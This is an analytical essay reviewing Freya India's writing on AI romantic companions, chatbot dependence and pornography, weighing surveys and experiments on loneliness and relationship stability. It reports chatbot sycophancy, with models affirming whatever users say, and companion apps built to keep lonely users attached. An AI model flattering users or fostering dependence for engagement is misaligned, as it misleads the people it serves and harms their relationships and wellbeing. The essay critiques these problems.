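Jewish Journal's reviewer complains that secular critics dismissed the book as conservative merely because it mentions divorce and the loss of religion and community. The critics have a stronger basis for the label than that, since India also recommends a return to family, religious and community commitments. But calling a claim conservative doesn't refute it, and whether divorce has made girls more anxious has to be settled by evidence.

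India says she didn't start from politics. She told The European Conservative that she grew up without religion or a political family, that her parents' divorce left her feeling she had no foundation, and that she later found Christians who shared her worries. She described herself as newly curious about faith but wary of becoming a personal brand as "the Christian conservative", which is consistent with the advice in her book.

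In her Free Press essay of May 2026, India also refused to side with either sex. She cited polling for the New Statesman in which 21 per cent of young British women had a negative view of men, compared with 7 per cent of young men who had a negative view of women. She thought commentators who blamed men for this had overlooked the magazine's own point that left-wing female influencers feed the hostility. The poll supports her claim that many young women distrust men, but it can't show whether they learned this from influencers or from the men they have met.

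## AI companions and the case for staying human

India's September 2023 essay *We Can't Compete With AI Girlfriends* dealt with AI companions, which are chatbots that people use as friends, romantic partners or confidants. She worried that young men would come to prefer them to women. She has written about AI several times since, focusing on how it affects the way people flirt, confide in each other, write and make decisions.

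### Partners made to order

Apps such as Replika, Eva AI and Dream Girlfriend let a user choose his companion's looks and personality. India expected this to hurt women in two ways, according to Best of AI's summary of the essay. They would compare their bodies with ones men had designed to their own taste, and more of them would develop body dysmorphia or seek cosmetic surgery. They would also have to compete with a girlfriend who always supports her boyfriend and never judges him. India hoped that people would eventually reject this perfection in favour of each other, but feared the damage it would do before then.

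Julian Kwasniewski shared India's dislike of the apps, but her title bothered him. In Crisis Magazine's *AI “Girlfriends” Prove Modern Men Don’t Think Women Are Human* (2024), he quoted her line that women's only hope is that most men "will want something human enough to resist", and objected to the idea of a contest. He argued that competitors need something in common, and that an algorithm has no body, will or history. This is hard to dispute as a point about what women are, but very different things can compete for people's time, and a man who spends every evening with Replika has none left for dating.

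Some men want to design a girlfriend. *Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) describes a study of Replika users on Reddit in which men enjoyed "training" the chatbot to be both innocent and sexy, with a limited amount of sass. But users are less often male than India's essay assumed. *Secret Soulmates* (Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues, 2026), a survey of young adults who already had a partner, found men only slightly more likely than women to use romantic AI companions. Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026) quotes a woman called Kay on her AI husband, Jack. If women are customers too, India's fear about looks matters less than her fear that people will get used to a partner who asks nothing of them.

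### Asking a chatbot for approval

By March 2025, India had become more afraid of people losing trust in themselves than of AI girlfriends. She told the blogger Gurwinder Bhogal this in an exchange of letters, which Gurwinder (2025) published as *Avoiding the Automation of your Heart*.

She asked him to imagine a young woman who checks with her boyfriend before she sends any email. Eventually somebody would tell her that she had given her boyfriend too much power, and she wouldn't be able to do anything without his permission. India thinks people are starting to treat ChatGPT the same way when they ask it to check a text message, write a birthday card or decide who is right in an argument. Each request makes them a little less confident, and so more likely to ask again. She admits that her generation had the habit before chatbots, when it relied on forums, dating-app scores and psychiatric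 labels.

Gurwinder agreed that people ceasing to think is a greater danger than machines starting to. But he called AI a "personality amplifier", giving the example of two people who use a chatbot to flirt. One sends the first line it produces, while the other asks for several, chooses between them and learns what works. He also recalled that Socrates, in Plato's *Phaedrus*, feared that writing would ruin people's memories. Gurwinder replied that writing did make people dependent on it, but gave them far more agency than it took. He recommends keeping a journal to exercise the mind, now that it no longer has to exert itself.

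Neither Gurwinder nor India offers much evidence beyond examples. Gurwinder's distinction is sensible, but it offers little reassurance about children, because he also thinks agency has to be developed, and a 12-year-old has had little time to develop it. India believes that people already have most of the wisdom they are looking for, but that noise has muffled it. Yet as a teenager her instinct was to edit her face before letting anyone see it, and someone else's judgement might have served her better.

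Her analogy to a controlling boyfriend, who withholds approval, also misses that chatbots usually go wrong by giving it too freely. Alex Cardinell, who runs the companion app Nomi.AI, told Axios that sycophancy is the hardest problem in his field, because models have no "internal concept of truth" and affirm whatever a user tells them. (Kay says that Jack does sometimes tell her no.) A young woman who consults a chatbot about a quarrel may come away too sure of herself, which is nearly the opposite of what India fears. Both could happen to the same person, who might depend on the chatbot for unearned confidence.

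### The comparison with pornography

India wrote about romance again in a 2026 article for the Washington Post. In a passage quoted by the Wheatley Institute, she said she was not surprised that young adults use AI companions, because this was "a predictable step for a generation that grew up with online pornography."

India compares AI companions to pornography. She argues that people hid their use of pornography from their partners, while others ignored or mocked those who worried about it, and some promoted it as healthy for individuals and couples. In her view, it then damaged her generation's relationships. She says people are now making similar arguments in favour of AI companions, which "may have similar consequences".

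India had already argued that pornography does damage in *The Mass Trauma of Porn*, which After Babel published with the subtitle "What have we done?" According to Fairer Disputations (2025), she argued that young men and women had been "gaslit by the lie" that using pornography is normal and healthy.

She explained to Henley how the harm might come about. She said Americans first see pornography at 12 on average, and on forums she found people who had seen it at six or eight. Many came across it by accident on social media or saw it at school. Girls saw it at about the same age as boys. Some of them won't go on a first date until 18, she told The European Conservative, almost a decade after watching violent pornography. They therefore learn what men and women do to each other long before they love anyone. India adds that teen magazines made it harder to object. When she was growing up, sending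 nude pictures seemed so normal that a girl who hesitated would feel frigid or insecure.

This is a believable account of how pornography could shape a child's expectations, though it is less clear how much it did. In the Washington Post, India points out that her generation dates less and has less sex than earlier ones did at the same age, and that fewer teenage girls want to marry than at any time in 30 years. But she told Henley that podcasts teaching girls to distrust men contributed to the same decline, and elsewhere she blames TikTok's relationship advice and phones. All of these may be partly responsible, in which case pornography explains only part of the decline, and she doesn't estimate how much. She also cites research associating pornography with cheating and worse relationships. That research at least concerns people who use pornography, although some of them may have turned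 to it because they were already unhappy with their partners.

India's argument from pornography to AI companions also needs more support. If people once gave false reassurance about pornography, that is a reason to distrust reassurance about AI, but it isn't evidence of harm, since people also defend things that turn out to be harmless. India needs to explain how companions could do the same kind of damage.

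Willoughby and colleagues cite two decades of research in which regular users of pornography formed unrealistic expectations of sex, and they think companions could do the same to expectations of a partner. Half of the regular companion users in their survey wished their real partner behaved more like the AI, and 56 per cent wished their conversations with their partner were more like those with the AI. Some may have partners who listen poorly, but these answers are close to what India predicted in 2023.

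Unlike pornography, an AI companion responds to its user. It can remember what he said last week, comfort him, and take his side against his girlfriend, so it competes with much more of a relationship than pornography does and could do more harm. But it could also help someone who has nobody to talk to, which few people would say of pornography.

Another essay in After Babel, introduced by Haidt and Rausch, compares AI companions with social media instead. It cites a study of 1,643 adults in several countries, which found that among people who used social media mainly to maintain relationships, those who spent more time on it were lonelier. This seems the closer comparison, because companies sell both as a form of connection. But lonely people may spend more time online to begin with, which weakens the evidence.

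### What *Secret Soulmates* can show

India's direct evidence about companions comes from *Secret Soulmates*, which the Wheatley Institute produced with the Institute for Family Studies. Both organisations promote marriage and family life, and *Secret Soulmates* calls love between a person and a chatbot "counterfeit" from the start. This is a reason to check what its figures measure, but not to dismiss them.

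The researchers surveyed young adults who were dating, engaged or married. About 15 per cent regularly used a chatbot that simulated a committed romantic partner, and another 20 to 30 per cent had experimented with one. Estimates vary. A Gallup survey of 2,500 people aged 18 to 28, single or not, found that 10 per cent had used a chatbot as a girlfriend or boyfriend in the past month. An earlier survey by Willoughby's team found that one in four people in their twenties did so regularly.

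The strongest support for India's parallel with pornography is how many users hide their use from their partners. Three in ten regular users said their partner knew nothing about it, and another quarter said their partner knew only part. More than two-thirds thought it at least somewhat important that their partner never learn the full extent. People don't usually hide things they expect a partner to find harmless. Yet many of the same users had few reservations about continuing.

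The most striking figure India uses comes from the Wheatley Institute, which says that regular use of AI companions lowered the likelihood of being in a stable relationship by 46 per cent. Everyone in the survey already had a partner, so the figure is about the stability of existing relationships, not the chance of finding a partner.

The survey also doesn't show that AI made those relationships less stable. It questioned each person only once, so it couldn't show whether the trouble or the chatbot came first. Willoughby and colleagues acknowledge that people in bad relationships may look for comfort from AI, or that using AI may make people less committed. But they put this caution under a heading that says secret soulmates "decrease the stability of real-life relationships", and the word "lowered" repeats the mistake.

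The size of the effect is also easy to misread without a baseline. Suppose that 80 per cent of people who don't use companions have stable relationships. If regular use goes with a 46 per cent lower probability, the figure for regular users is 43 per cent. If it goes with 46 per cent lower odds, which is how researchers often express such results, the figure is 68 per cent. Both would be worrying, but the first drop is much larger.

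A better study would follow couples from before either partner tried an AI companion. Researchers could instead pay randomly chosen users to stop for six weeks, as Allcott and colleagues did with Instagram, and see whether their relationships improved.

### Do companions relieve loneliness?

Some experimental evidence favours AI companions. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues found that people felt less lonely after talking to an AI companion. The improvement was about as large as after talking to another person, and larger than after watching YouTube videos. In a separate week-long study, companions continued to reduce loneliness. Feeling heard seemed to explain much of the benefit.

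This is a problem for the view that a chatbot can only pretend to help. But a brief conversation with a person is an easier standard to meet than a friendship, and India worries about what happens over years.

A longer experiment was less encouraging. Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. The researchers randomly assigned participants to different kinds of conversation, and to text or voice, but not to different amounts of use, so the heaviest users may already have been growing lonelier and more withdrawn. ChatGPT is also a general assistant, and an app built to act as a girlfriend might affect people differently.

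The two studies suggest that a companion can help on a lonely evening, and that heavy use is at best a warning sign. Muldoon and Parke explain why a company might not mind heavy use. They describe an "engagement–wellbeing paradox", in which users want to be less lonely but the developer earns more from those who stay attached. They call the result "cruel companionship", where a user becomes attached to a product that cannot meet the need it was sold to meet. Their argument is theoretical, and they don't measure how often this happens.

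Muldoon and Parke's account is very close to India's idea of a substitute, but it comes from the left. India starts with divorce, absent neighbours and declining faith, while they start with cuts to mental health services, community facilities and welfare. The two explanations are compatible but point to different remedies, because if Muldoon and Parke are right, a young woman who deletes her companion app may still have nowhere to go.

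Kate Devlin, professor of AI and society at King's College London, disagrees with India more fundamentally. In Byline Times' *There's a Value in What We Produce Because We Feel*, she says there is nothing wrong with finding genuine happiness with an AI companion. She compares it to loving a character in a novel or having a crush on a celebrity, and thinks it becomes damaging when it harms someone's daily life. She calls the deaths that have followed some chatbot conversations "edge" cases among many millions of users, though she doesn't dismiss them. Devlin also opposes Britain's plan to ban social media for children under 16, the age at which India would first allow it. She would rather change the platforms by ending infinite scroll and autoplay.

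Devlin is right that the worst cases are little guide to the typical user. But she also says that companies keep their data from researchers, who have to rely on discussion forums and people's own reports, so it is hard to know whether the millions of other users are fine. The harm that concerns India is a gradual loss of interest in real partners, which would rarely produce a case for anyone to report. People have long treated machines socially while knowing that they were pretending, but users now tell Devlin, "I know it's not real, but my one is real".

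### *You Have To Be Human*

Devlin's and India's views are closer on what people make. India (2026) began *You Have To Be Human*, published in After Babel on 4 February 2026, by admitting that she felt hopeless. She had spent years on a book and expected AI to automate books soon. Then it occurred to her that if few people were interested in being a person, this might be the best time to be one.

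She argues in the essay that her generation had become machine-like before chatbots arrived. They hid their opinions, adopted an agreeable voice, stayed indoors and managed their personal brands, until many of them were "functioning like autocomplete". She blames a culture in which young people were told that everything they felt was valid, but were never forgiven for a mistake.

This and her essay on algorithms, in which feeds push young people towards extremes, can both be true if a few people post the extreme material and the rest watch and keep quiet. The comparison with machines is less exact. A person who says only what is safe because she fears humiliation is behaving in a very human way, as courtiers and office workers did long before Instagram. Chatbots also learned much of their manner from human writing and from people who rated their answers, so some of the resemblance comes from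 machines copying people.

India also claims that ordinary human things will become valuable as they become rare. When everyone else generates their wedding speeches, she argues, guests will remember the one that rambles. She tells young readers to have convictions, take risks, go outside and write in a way that AI can't imitate. Devlin gives some support for the claim that rarity will add value. She says that people's attitudes change when they learn that AI made something, and that they turn to craft when goods become mass-produced, as they did with woodwork and small breweries.

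Rarity helps only if somebody wants the human version and can recognise it. A wedding guest knows the speaker, but a stranger reading an essay online may not know who or what wrote it. India earns her living from essays, so her advice may work better for eulogies than for her own work. She more or less concedes this at the end, when she says nobody knows what will happen to writing.

Her advice that the next generation outdo AI and "come up with ideas it couldn't generate" has aged badly in under a year, because very few people will ever meet that standard now. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, that he had found with the company's AI (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The next day, the community behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks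 every step of a proof, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Her better argument, which doesn't depend on originality, is that an apology matters because the person who did the harm is making it. A clumsy apology from that person can be worth more than a polished one from a machine. The same goes for asking someone out, which India wants young people to do in person, with their faces flushed. In both cases, the person speaking takes a risk that AI can't take for them, however much it improves.

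India proposes no policies in the essay. She does not discuss how governments should regulate AI or whether people could lose control of it, either there or in her opening letter to Gurwinder. She leaves the work to young people and asks a lot of them. A 15-year-old who follows her advice will say things that bother people, possibly while a classmate is filming, and will get some of them wrong and apologise.
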